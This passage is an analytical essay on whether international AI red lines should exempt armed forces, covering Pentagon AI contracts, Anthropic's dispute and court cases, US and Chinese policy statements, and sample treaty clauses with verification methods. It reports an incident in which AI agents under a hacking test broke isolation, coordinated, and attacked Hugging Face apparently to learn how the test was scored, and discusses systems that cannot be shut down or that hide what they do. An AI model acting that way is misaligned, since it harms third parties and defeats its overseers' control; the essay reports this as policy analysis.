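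The Pentagon has since expanded these arrangements. In May 2026 it signed agreements with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Oracle, SpaceX and Reflection AI to put AI on its classified networks (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*). In August, xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

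Anthropic is missing from both lists because it fell out with the Pentagon over limits on military use. Until then, its models had been deeply embedded in classified work. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* reports that US forces used its Claude models in the conflict with Iran and the operation against the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. A senior official told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other companies' models by September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon could change suppliers within months because several companies sell models of similar ability.

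The evidence on China comes mostly from tenders, which show what its armed forces want but not always what they use. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of requests that the People's Liberation Army published in 2023 and 2024. Their institute, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), has also reviewed requests to deploy models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek (CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*). IANS reported that the congressional committees traced the army's interest in commercial models back to at least October 2024, the date of a notice seeking models from the Chinese developer Zhipu for a military office network.

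In CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, eleven of the fifteen organisations with the most AI contracts were state-owned enterprises or research institutions linked to defence, so commercial AI companies do not appear to dominate Chinese military procurement. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, reported extensive military interest in DeepSeek, but Reuters could not verify all the tenders it cited, according to the Taipei Times (2025). The tenders still show that China's army, like America's, wants models that companies first developed for civilian customers.

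### How an exemption spreads

A company could escape a limit on training by presenting a project as defence work. It would need a willing ministry, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether the military purpose was real. Senator Warren complained in a letter that the Pentagon had announced the May agreements with virtually no contractual details (Senator Warren's office, 2026). The documents that Biddle obtained were released only after a lawsuit and are heavily redacted. A company does not need a civilian product first, since TechSpot reported that Reflection AI had not yet released a model when its agreement with the Pentagon became public. Nothing suggests that Reflection AI was avoiding any rule, but an AI treaty with a military exemption would give other companies a reason to use defence work to avoid its limits.

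A rule that exempts only models with an exclusively military purpose, as the EU's rule does for AI systems, would stop a company from selling an exempt model to the public. But the company could still reuse its training methods and experienced staff to build a civilian model. It could also train the civilian model on the military model's answers. This technique, known as distillation, can pass on some of a model's abilities without copying its weights. Chinese military researchers have used the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in this way to train their own systems, according to a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents (AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026)). A company could do this much more easily with its own model.

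A military model can also return to civilian use. Sometimes this happens openly, as when an army lends a system to the police. Biddle found that the July 2025 contracts provide for information to flow both ways between the Pentagon and the companies, so lessons from military work may improve commercial products.

Theft is a more dangerous way for military technology to end up outside the military. The US National Security Agency developed a tool called EternalBlue to break into Windows computers. An anonymous group published it in April 2017, and within a month criminals or foreign agents had built it into WannaCry, a program that disrupted British hospitals. Russian officers also used it in the NotPetya cyberattack.

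A stolen military AI model might be worse than a stolen civilian one if its developer had removed safeguards. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a contract document in which the Pentagon asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected the wording and that the final contract omits it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation, so the document doesn't establish that the Pentagon received the model it wanted. There are innocent reasons for such a request, since a civilian model may refuse to answer a bomb disposal officer's questions about explosives, but a thief could ask a stolen military model the same questions.

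The exemption can also spread without any transfer, because one set of weights can serve both civilian and military customers. The red line would then apply to the copy on public servers but not to the identical copy on a classified network. Safety tests of the public copy would at first be informative about the classified one too, but less so if the armed forces retrained it. When the 2025 contracts were announced, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, asked whether the companies had supplied their raw weights, DefenseScoop reported. Armed forces that hold the weights can modify a model without the developer's involvement, and anyone can do so when a company publishes them. The Pentagon is interested in Nvidia's open models partly because it can modify them this way, and the Chinese notice of October 2024 was a request for models that the military could adapt.

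A military exemption would most weaken a ban on possessing a dangerous capability. A company would have to remove the capability from its public model, but it could lawfully keep the unmodified version for a defence customer. A burglar or a disloyal employee might still steal that version, or the system itself might escape.

### Does accident risk depend on the customer?

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. The agents were being tested on their hacking skills and had no permission to attack a real company. In August METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI, reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to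 find out how the test was scored.

This accident resulted from capable agents, a task that rewarded hacking, and isolation that failed, and no customer had any part in it. A defence laboratory could have all three, and it may run such tests more often because cyber operations are part of its job. The cyber range in the Chinese procurement notice would be a similar setting. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues more generally that military AI will probably have the same weaknesses as any other AI.

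The consequences of the accident may depend on the customer. Classified networks are separate from the public internet, so agents on them would find it harder to reach a company like Hugging Face, but they might reach intelligence files or the controls of a weapon instead. Disclosure would also be less likely. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, OpenAI concluded four days later that its agents were probably responsible, and outside investigators published their findings the following month. If the same thing happened inside a secret programme, other laboratories might never learn which safeguards had failed.

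### How much would an exempting rule still cover?

Armed forces have more experience than AI companies with machines that can kill large numbers of people. An officer who fires a missile without permission faces a court martial, and commanders can order every unit to stop using a faulty system. The US military's engineering standard MIL-STD-882 requires programmes to eliminate hazards where possible, reduce the rest, and judge them against defined levels of acceptable risk. If a defence ministry applied that standard rigorously to frontier AI, it might be more careful than a start-up racing to release a product.

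But an existing standard helps only if the ministry applies it. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that the rush to adopt AI is making ministries less strict about this. In their view, AI companies have borrowed terms such as "safety case" from engineering and given them looser meanings, so a model can appear to meet a military standard when it does not. They contrast this with the early nuclear industry, where Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, proposed that a nuclear plant should impose no more risk than people accept in everyday life, about 100 deaths a year per million people. Governments have not agreed on a comparable figure for AI.

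Shanahan had a similar worry about the 2025 contracts. According to DefenseScoop, the Pentagon had answered questions about safety by referring to "risk management practices", and he thought it should have said plainly that it would work with the companies on testing. He was criticising a press statement, so this is weak evidence about what testers did, but it does show that the military's reputation for rigour is no substitute for published test results. Commanders can discipline an officer who disobeys, but the chain of command was not designed for software that ignores an instruction or hides what it is doing.

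A better argument for accepting an exemption is that no armed force is publicly known to have trained a frontier model from scratch. The Pentagon mostly adapts commercial models, and its 2025 contracts were worth at most $200 million each over two years, whereas a large AI data centre costs billions. China's army is also seeking commercial models. A limit on what companies may train for civilian customers would therefore also limit what armed forces could buy, even if it did not mention them. If these patterns hold, a rule with a military exemption might cover most of the training that could lead to a loss of control or to widespread help with biological weapons. It would not provide similar coverage of nuclear launch or autonomous weapons, where there is hardly any civilian activity.

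That coverage would last only while armed forces were content with commercial models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said in September that relying on a single company had been a mistake because its model might not have "kept up with the frontier", Vincent reported. A civilian limit would hold back every commercial model at once. Finke points out that better data and algorithms would still bring some progress under the limit. But a ministry that shared Michael's concern would have a new reason to pay for a larger model of its own, which the exemption would allow.

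## Will governments accept limits on their own military AI?

A defence ministry exempt from an international red line would still be bound by any limits its own government had set. The United States publishes more of these limits than China or Russia, but in 2026 it withdrew some and began rewriting others. That year it also blacklisted a supplier that insisted on limits of its own. The US and Chinese presidents reached an understanding the same year about keeping humans involved in military decisions.

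### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers to ensure that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or request further instructions.

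The directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons but bans no category of weapon. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a weapon before development begins, and a similar group must approve it before troops receive it. Defensive guns such as the Phalanx are exempt from this review if a person supervises them, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it when the military need is urgent. The directive does not cover cyber tools, so it would not require a review of an AI agent that copied itself through an enemy's network.

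In a 2018 paper for the CCW talks, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term and said that people could exercise judgement by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A commander could therefore comply by choosing an area to attack and sending in drones that pick their own targets, provided the drones had passed the review and the attack was lawful.

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memo that told officials to write "any lawful use" into the department's AI contracts. He argued that moving too slowly was riskier than using imperfectly aligned models, meaning ones that do not always behave as people intend. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), the memo "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgement. That probably overstates the memo's legal effect, because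 the requirement is in the directive, which President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update five months later. He would have had no reason to do so if the memo had already removed the requirement.

### The list of prohibited uses

President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 of October 2024 went further than the directive. It came with a framework that listed uses of AI forbidden to every national security agency, the nearest thing the United States has had to red lines for its own armed forces and intelligence services. Among other things, agencies could not use AI to:

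- remove a human from actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons
- track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights
- infer someone's religion, ethnicity or political identity from biometric data alone
- estimate civilian casualties before an attack without rigorous testing and trained human oversight

Some of the other prohibitions covered only conduct that was already unlawful, so they added little. The nuclear prohibition added more, because no statute required a human at each of those steps.

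The framework's list was almost certainly rescinded after nineteen months. On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance", and the framework was guidance of that kind. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the campaign group EPIC accused the administration of paying only lip service to constitutional rights.

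The new memorandum does contain limits. National security agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". They must also make sure that their systems are controllable, which the memorandum defines as being able to monitor a system and take corrective action. This is close to the Global Call's proposed line on systems that people cannot switch off, but it is a design goal rather than a prohibition. The public text does not mention nuclear weapons, though a classified annex might. Congress declared in its December 2024 defence act that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. Trump cannot rescind that act, but the provision is a statement of policy, which is weaker than a ban.

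| Document | Main limit | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2012, revised 2023) | Human judgement over force; senior review | In force, unless the Pentagon has replaced it with the update Trump ordered |
| National Security Memorandum 25 and its framework (2024) | List of prohibited uses | Rescinded |
| Hegseth's AI strategy memo (January 2026) | Use must be lawful | Apparently in force |
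| NSPM-11 (June 2026) | No censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance; controllable systems | In force |

Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline. During that period, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the department should update its definitions without starting again, since nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant.

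### How firmly these rules bind

US military planners expect humans to have a smaller role in targeting. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new doctrine on how commanders choose targets. It has not released the doctrine, but NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, relaying Bloomberg's reporting, quotes from it. A human now initiates each action, but the doctrine foresees systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and warns that the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems". It also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI but does not supply them.

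The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both that statement and the passage on autonomy can be accurate, because the statement describes the present and the passage comes from a chapter on the future of targeting. Moving people from approving attacks to monitoring them matters because someone who must approve an attack can prevent it by doing nothing, while someone monitoring it has to notice a mistake and step in before the weapon hits.

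The Pentagon is also creating an Autonomous Warfare Command, to be led by a four-star officer. Hegseth announced it on 30 September, as The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reported. Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Creating the command breaks no rule, because it can keep humans in charge of its drones. But it gives a senior officer a professional interest in how the Pentagon writes the next version of the directive.

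Inside the armed forces, a directive is an order, and an officer who ignores it risks their career. Outsiders cannot enforce NSPM-11 against the government in court, because it expressly creates no right to do so. A president can also revoke a memorandum with a signature, as Trump did with Biden's. A statute would last longer. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human accountability and judgement in military AI, but Congress had not passed either by late November, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*.

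### Anthropic's two refusals

A supplier can also limit what an army does with its product, through the contract or through the way it trains the model. Anthropic tried to do this. According to its petition to an appeals court, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon started using its Claude models in March 2025 under a usage policy for government customers, but in September 2025 insisted on having them for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

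Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the refusals in a public statement on 26 February 2026. He argued that frontier models were not yet reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. On surveillance, he worried that the law had fallen behind. American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble those scattered records into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life.

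Both refusals were narrower than the corresponding red lines in the Global Call. The company's objection to surveillance covered only Americans, and its argument against autonomous weapons could stop applying once the models improved.

Days before the talks collapsed, Hegseth proposed compelling Anthropic to provide its technology under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. On 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Hegseth announced the same day that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label governments had reserved for foreign adversaries, and that military contractors had to cut commercial ties with it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026). Formal notices followed on 4 March under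 two procurement laws.

### OpenAI's agreement

Human Rights Watch noted that Hegseth quickly signed a deal with OpenAI, which accepted "any lawful use". OpenAI nevertheless announced its own red lines at the end of February. It ruled out using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. It also said it would run its models only in the cloud, keep control of their safety systems, and involve its own security-cleared staff. A few days later, it announced extra wording against intentional surveillance of Americans.

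The contract excerpts OpenAI published show how a company can accept all lawful uses and still claim to have red lines. The contract bars the Pentagon from using the system to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The restriction therefore depends largely on the government's own rules, above all Directive 3000.09. OpenAI said the contract refers to those rules as they stood when it was signed, so later changes would not loosen it. Trump has now ordered a new version of the directive, so this protection would be valuable if a court read the contract the same way and if anyone outside the two organisations could find out about a breach.

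Running the model only in the cloud is a more practical limit. A drone that has lost its radio link cannot use a model in a distant data centre, so this limit makes some autonomous weapons difficult to build, whatever the contract allows. It does much less to prevent surveillance, because analysts can send records to the cloud.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic brought two cases because Hegseth had used two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and upheld four of the company's five claims on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, which the First Amendment protects, and had given the company no chance to respond. Mondaq reported that one internal memo gave Anthropic's dealings with the press as the reason for raising its risk level.

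Lin also examined whether the fear of sabotage was genuine. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, she found that Anthropic had no hidden access to models running on national security systems. She saw a contradiction in Hegseth's earlier threat to compel the company to supply its technology, since doing so would have treated it as essential. The government had also kept discussing the use of Anthropic's Mythos model. But she did not give the company a right to the government's business, and wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

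On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law covers the risk that someone may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that these words describe hostile acts. The majority took "manipulate" to mean arrange, operate or control, so the case depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Because Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, the judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse military ones.

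The evidence for that fear was weaker than the ruling suggests. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the government version of Claude after deployment. The court relied instead on Anthropic's role in training the model, the possibility that it could offer updates, and past refusals that the company had later fixed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

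The majority said it did not disagree with the California ruling, and both decisions can stand because they apply different laws. The Pentagon needed only one valid designation, so it can keep removing Claude from its systems and can forbid contractors to use it in defence work. The appeals court's ruling does not bar other federal agencies from buying Anthropic's products.

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to reconsider, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed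 rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided as of 20 November, so the designation remained in place.

That day the Pentagon's Emil Michael repeated on television that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that he complained of restrictions on battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are much broader than the two Anthropic says it kept. He may have been describing the usage policy before the company's concessions, or the two sides may disagree about what the remaining restrictions would rule out in practice.

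### Should a company set the limits?

The Pentagon holds that once it has bought a technology, it must be free to use it for any lawful purpose, without a vendor deciding which operations are acceptable. Trump's June memorandum gives the democratic version of this argument, tracing public trust in the armed forces to "an unbroken chain of command and accountability" that starts with the democratic process. Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. Companies also cannot see most of the intelligence behind an operation, and a commander who relied on several models might have to work around a different set of corporate rules for each.

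This is a good argument about who should make the final decisions on military policy, but it is less persuasive as a reason to punish a company that declines to sell. Anthropic could not stop the Pentagon from switching to other suppliers, and the Pentagon soon did so. It would be different if every leading company refused at once, because a handful of executives would then have decided what weapons the country could have.

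The companies' defenders can also question how democratic "any lawful use" is, since it leaves the decision to the executive where Congress has passed no law. No American statute forbids fully autonomous weapons, and Directive 3000.09 is a policy that the Pentagon can rewrite. Voters also cannot judge limits they are not allowed to read, such as those in unreleased targeting doctrine or a classified annex. A supplier may know more than a general about when its model fails, but it can share that knowledge as advice or test results without holding a veto.

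The June memorandum is meant to remove the technical means of such a veto. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year. Armies understandably don't want suppliers to be able to switch off their equipment in wartime. But under these rules, a company could not enforce a red line after delivery, even if it discovered that the armed forces were breaking it.

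The Pentagon's "any lawful use" formula favours red lines in one respect. If Congress banned a use of AI, or the United States gave a treaty ban the force of domestic law, every contract with that wording would exclude the use without any company having to insist. A government that argues that elected institutions should set the limits also has little ground to object in principle when they set one.

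### What Biden and Trump agreed with Xi

Unlike a directive or a contract, a limit agreed with a rival gives each side something in return. When Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, the White House announced that both had affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They had also stressed that countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The Chinese government's summary repeated the point, according to *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí duy trì*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai.

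The statement Biden agreed with Xi was narrower than the rule he had given his own agencies three weeks earlier. That rule required human involvement in the actions that inform a nuclear decision and those that carry it out. The statement covered only the decision itself, so it did not restrict an AI system that gave a president a false warning of incoming missiles. Trump has since rescinded the broader national rule.

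In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the administration's preferred term for AI. China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither arrangement forbids anything, but the channel could still prevent an accidental war. If an American cyber agent escaped from a test and damaged a Chinese power company, Washington could explain what had happened before Beijing decided that it was under attack. The channel would work only if a government were willing to admit an accident in a secret programme.

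Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. No written statement has appeared, so the terms rest on his account. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing them in two ways. He first said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Later in the interview, he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

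These wordings would allow very different things. Suppose a general orders an offensive with a thousand drones, and each drone then finds and attacks its own targets. This satisfies the later wording because a human launched the operation. A rule that humans must be involved in any military decision would require a person to take part in every choice of target. Read literally, that rule would even forbid the Phalanx's automatic mode, which the US Navy is unlikely to give up. The later, narrower wording is therefore more plausible, and American policy already meets it.

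China's account differs from both. According to Rediff (2026), the state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent AI security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". This wording is broader than Bessent's because it could cover a civilian model that escapes its developer's control, but it does not mention military decisions or commit China to anything specific about its army. Xinhua also reported only what Xi proposed, whereas Bessent described something both leaders had accepted.

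Other American accounts support Bessent only in part. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and moderate regulations for safety, and the White House did not answer a request for details before Frudd's article appeared. At the CCW conference that week, American delegates said only that the leaders had discussed human control of autonomous weapons. According to Fakti.bg's *Trump and Xi agree on human control over military AI*, Bessent did not make clear whether there was a written mechanism or a schedule for further talks.

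### Why these statements and not the summit's?

In February 2026 neither country endorsed the A Coruña summit's document on military AI, although it was also non-binding. Fear of legal obligations therefore cannot explain why the same governments accept statements to each other but not the summit document.

Reciprocity partly explains why a government might accept a limit in a bilateral deal but not in a summit text. An American president who promises Xi to keep humans in control gets the same promise from the only rival with comparable AI. Endorsing a summit text that China has refused would get no promise from China, and China can reason the same way about the United States. But reciprocity can't be the whole reason, since the United States endorsed the Seoul text in 2024 without China.

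The change of administration probably explains more of the American position, as it does with the American votes on autonomous weapons. Trump's officials object to global governance of AI, but Trump has been willing to discuss the subject with Xi in person. China endorsed the first summit's document in 2023 but neither of the later ones. Xi was in power throughout, so a change of leadership can't explain the shift. Perhaps China objected to the later texts or to who was sponsoring them. The accounts the two governments have published of their talks with each other don't settle the matter.

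The bilateral statements also commit governments to less than summit documents do. Both presidents can promise to keep nuclear decisions under human control without giving up any weapons. Each government decides for itself what counts as control, and no other country takes part in a follow-up meeting where it could challenge that decision. Summit documents usually include practical measures, such as testing and training, against which critics can judge an army.

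Bessent told CNBC that the understanding had "nothing to do with" the race for AI, which he said the United States had to keep winning. Both governments apparently think they can keep humans in control of major operations while building military AI as fast as they can.

### What the statements oblige anyone to do

An unwritten promise can bind a state. In 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice held Norway to an oral assurance that its foreign minister had given a Danish diplomat about Greenland. In 1974 its successor, the International Court of Justice, found that public statements by France's president and ministers had bound the country to end atmospheric nuclear tests.

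A statement binds a state only if the state meant to be bound, and judges look for clear and specific terms. France had promised to stop a particular kind of nuclear test after a particular series. The Trump–Xi understanding has no agreed wording, and the fullest account of it comes from a treasury secretary's television interview. The 2024 statement is clearer, but affirming a "need" for human control falls short of promising to maintain it. Neither the United States nor China accepts the International Court's general jurisdiction, so a court is unlikely to rule on either one.

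In practice, both statements work as political commitments. An official in Washington or Beijing who opposes automating some part of nuclear command can point out that the president has told the other side it will not happen. A government that openly reversed its position would alarm its rival. These pressures are hard to measure, and they are weakest when a change is secret or gradual, such as when targeting doctrine replaces human approval with human monitoring.

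TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the November understanding would work or who would check compliance. The two governments would first have to decide which operations are "major" and how much a human must do to count as involved. Until they do, either army could let machines choose individual targets and still claim to be following the understanding.

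## How could a red line cover military developers and still be checked?

A treaty on frontier AI would need precise wording and a way to verify that states comply, both of which the Trump–Xi understanding lacks. Its drafters could cover military developers fully, partly or at a later date, and that choice affects which governments might join and what inspectors would have to see.

### One red line in four designs

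The sample clauses below concern a red line against AI systems that people cannot shut down. They are illustrations for comparison, and no government has proposed them. In each clause, an "unstoppable system" means an AI system that can keep running after its operators have ordered it to stop.

A treaty could bind everybody but prohibit only an outcome that no army wants.

> A ban that applies to everyone could read, "No Party shall, under any circumstances, develop or use an unstoppable system, or allow anyone under its jurisdiction to do so."

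Defence ministries might accept this because it would restrict them so little. Trump already told American agencies in a June memorandum to keep their AI controllable, and an army could still build a very destructive cyber agent as long as the off switch worked. As written, though, the clause would ban some of the drones now flying in Ukraine, because a drone that has lost its radio link cannot receive an order to stop. Drafters could exempt systems that stop by themselves within a few hours, as a drone does when its battery runs out.

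Inspectors could check compliance by watching a drill. The operators would order the system to stop, and a meter would show the power to its chips falling, so the inspectors would not need to see a screen. A drill would prove only that the system stopped that day, at a site the inspectors already knew about.

Governments could instead write a civilian treaty and deal with armed forces in a separate protocol.

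For example, the treaty could read, "Each Party shall prevent everyone under its jurisdiction, except its armed forces and security services, from developing or using an unstoppable system." A military protocol could then read, "Each Party to this protocol shall apply the same prohibition to its armed forces and security services."

Under this wording, the treaty still covers companies that work for a defence ministry, which matters because armed forces buy most of their advanced models. If the drafters allow it, a state could join the protocol without joining the treaty. The United States has never ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child, but in 2002 it ratified its protocol on children in armed conflict, which restricts how armies recruit and deploy people under 18. But the main military powers might never join the protocol, in which case the treaty would work like a permanent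 exemption.

An exemption can also carry conditions, as paragraph 14 of the IAEA's model safeguards agreement does for submarine fuel.

> *Illustration, conditional exemption:* The prohibition does not apply to military work, provided that the Party (a) declares every military site that holds more than 1,000 AI chips; (b) keeps at each site a power cutoff that no AI system controls, and tests it every six months; (c) warns other Parties within 24 hours of losing control of a system that could affect them; and (d) applies the prohibition before it moves any system to civilian use.

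An army would have to disclose that a programme exists but would not have to describe it. The requirement to declare sites may be the most useful condition, because an undeclared site would break the treaty whatever its chips had been used for. To show a violation, other states would have to prove only that the site existed and how many chips it held.

The last design gives armed forces a full exemption for a limited time.

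An exemption with a review date could read: "The prohibition does not apply to activities for national defence or national security. This exemption ends five years after the treaty enters into force unless two-thirds of the Parties vote to renew it."

Military powers would find a five-year exemption the easiest option to sign, but it would leave all the gaps of a full exemption during those five years. The review date would have little effect if the clause only called a conference that needed consensus to change the text. The sample clause therefore makes the exemption lapse by default, although a government that loses a vote on renewing it can still leave the treaty.

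| Design | Likely support | Coverage of armed forces | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on everyone | Potentially wide, since armies give up little | Complete, but for one outcome | Fair at known sites, poor elsewhere |
| Treaty and protocol | Wide for the treaty, doubtful for the protocol | Contractors at once, armies only if their state joins the protocol | As for the ban, where the protocol applies |
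| Conditional exemption | Moderate, since states must admit to programmes | Minimum safeguards | Best, because inspectors mostly count sites and chips |
| Exemption with a review date | Widest at first | None until it ends | No military sites to check, but disputes over what counts as military |

These ratings are judgements based on how governments treated earlier agreements. The last row is less simple than it looks, because an inspector at a company's data centre could be denied access to part of it on the grounds that the work there is for defence.

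### What inspectors need to learn

Governments have long refused inspections that might expose their secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that in past verification it was politically crucial to prevent leaks that create serious security risks, and somewhat less crucial to prevent leaks of trade secrets. An AI laboratory has many secrets of both kinds, including model weights, training methods and data.

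Inspectors may need little access to military equipment to check compliance with a ban. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, although the two looked identical from outside. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, experts built a detector that told them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off, so inspectors could identify a missile without opening it.

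The same paper warns that AI has no equivalent. No instrument can show in advance that a model will cause harm, or whether it would resist being shut down, and methods for studying the inside of a neural network are not yet mature enough to convince experts everywhere.

### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the best-developed rules for inspecting a secret site. Any party can demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another party's territory, including a military base. The host may then limit what inspectors see, under rules known as managed access. Suppose one state suspects another of making nerve agent in a laboratory on an army base:

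1. The accusing state sends its request to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The organisation's Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and needs three-quarters of its members to do so.
2. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. Within 12 hours of their landing, it must start recording the vehicles that leave the site.
3. The host brings the team to the edge of the site within 36 hours of landing. The two sides may then argue for up to 72 hours about where the boundary of the inspection runs. If they cannot agree, the host's boundary stands.
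4. The team goes inside no later than 108 hours after landing. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals are present. It may also let the inspectors choose only some of the rooms, at random, or in exceptional cases admit a single inspector to part of the site.
5. If the host keeps something hidden, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the hidden object has nothing to do with the accusation.
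6. The team has up to 84 hours on site unless the host agrees to more. It then reports, and the Executive Council considers whether the host broke the convention or the accuser abused the procedure.

The host therefore decides how to show that it is complying, but it must try. No state had used the procedure by 2025, although inspectors have practised it in exercises, so it is an untested precedent for the most sensitive sites.

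The convention's inspection procedure would work poorly for AI for two reasons. First, it lets the host log off its computers, which are what inspectors would need to examine at an AI developer. Second, delay would matter more. Nerve agents leave residues that a laboratory may still detect after a clean-up, whereas a developer with 108 hours could copy a model to a disk, erase the original and carry the disk away. Inspectors would therefore need instruments that had been recording since before anyone made an accusation.

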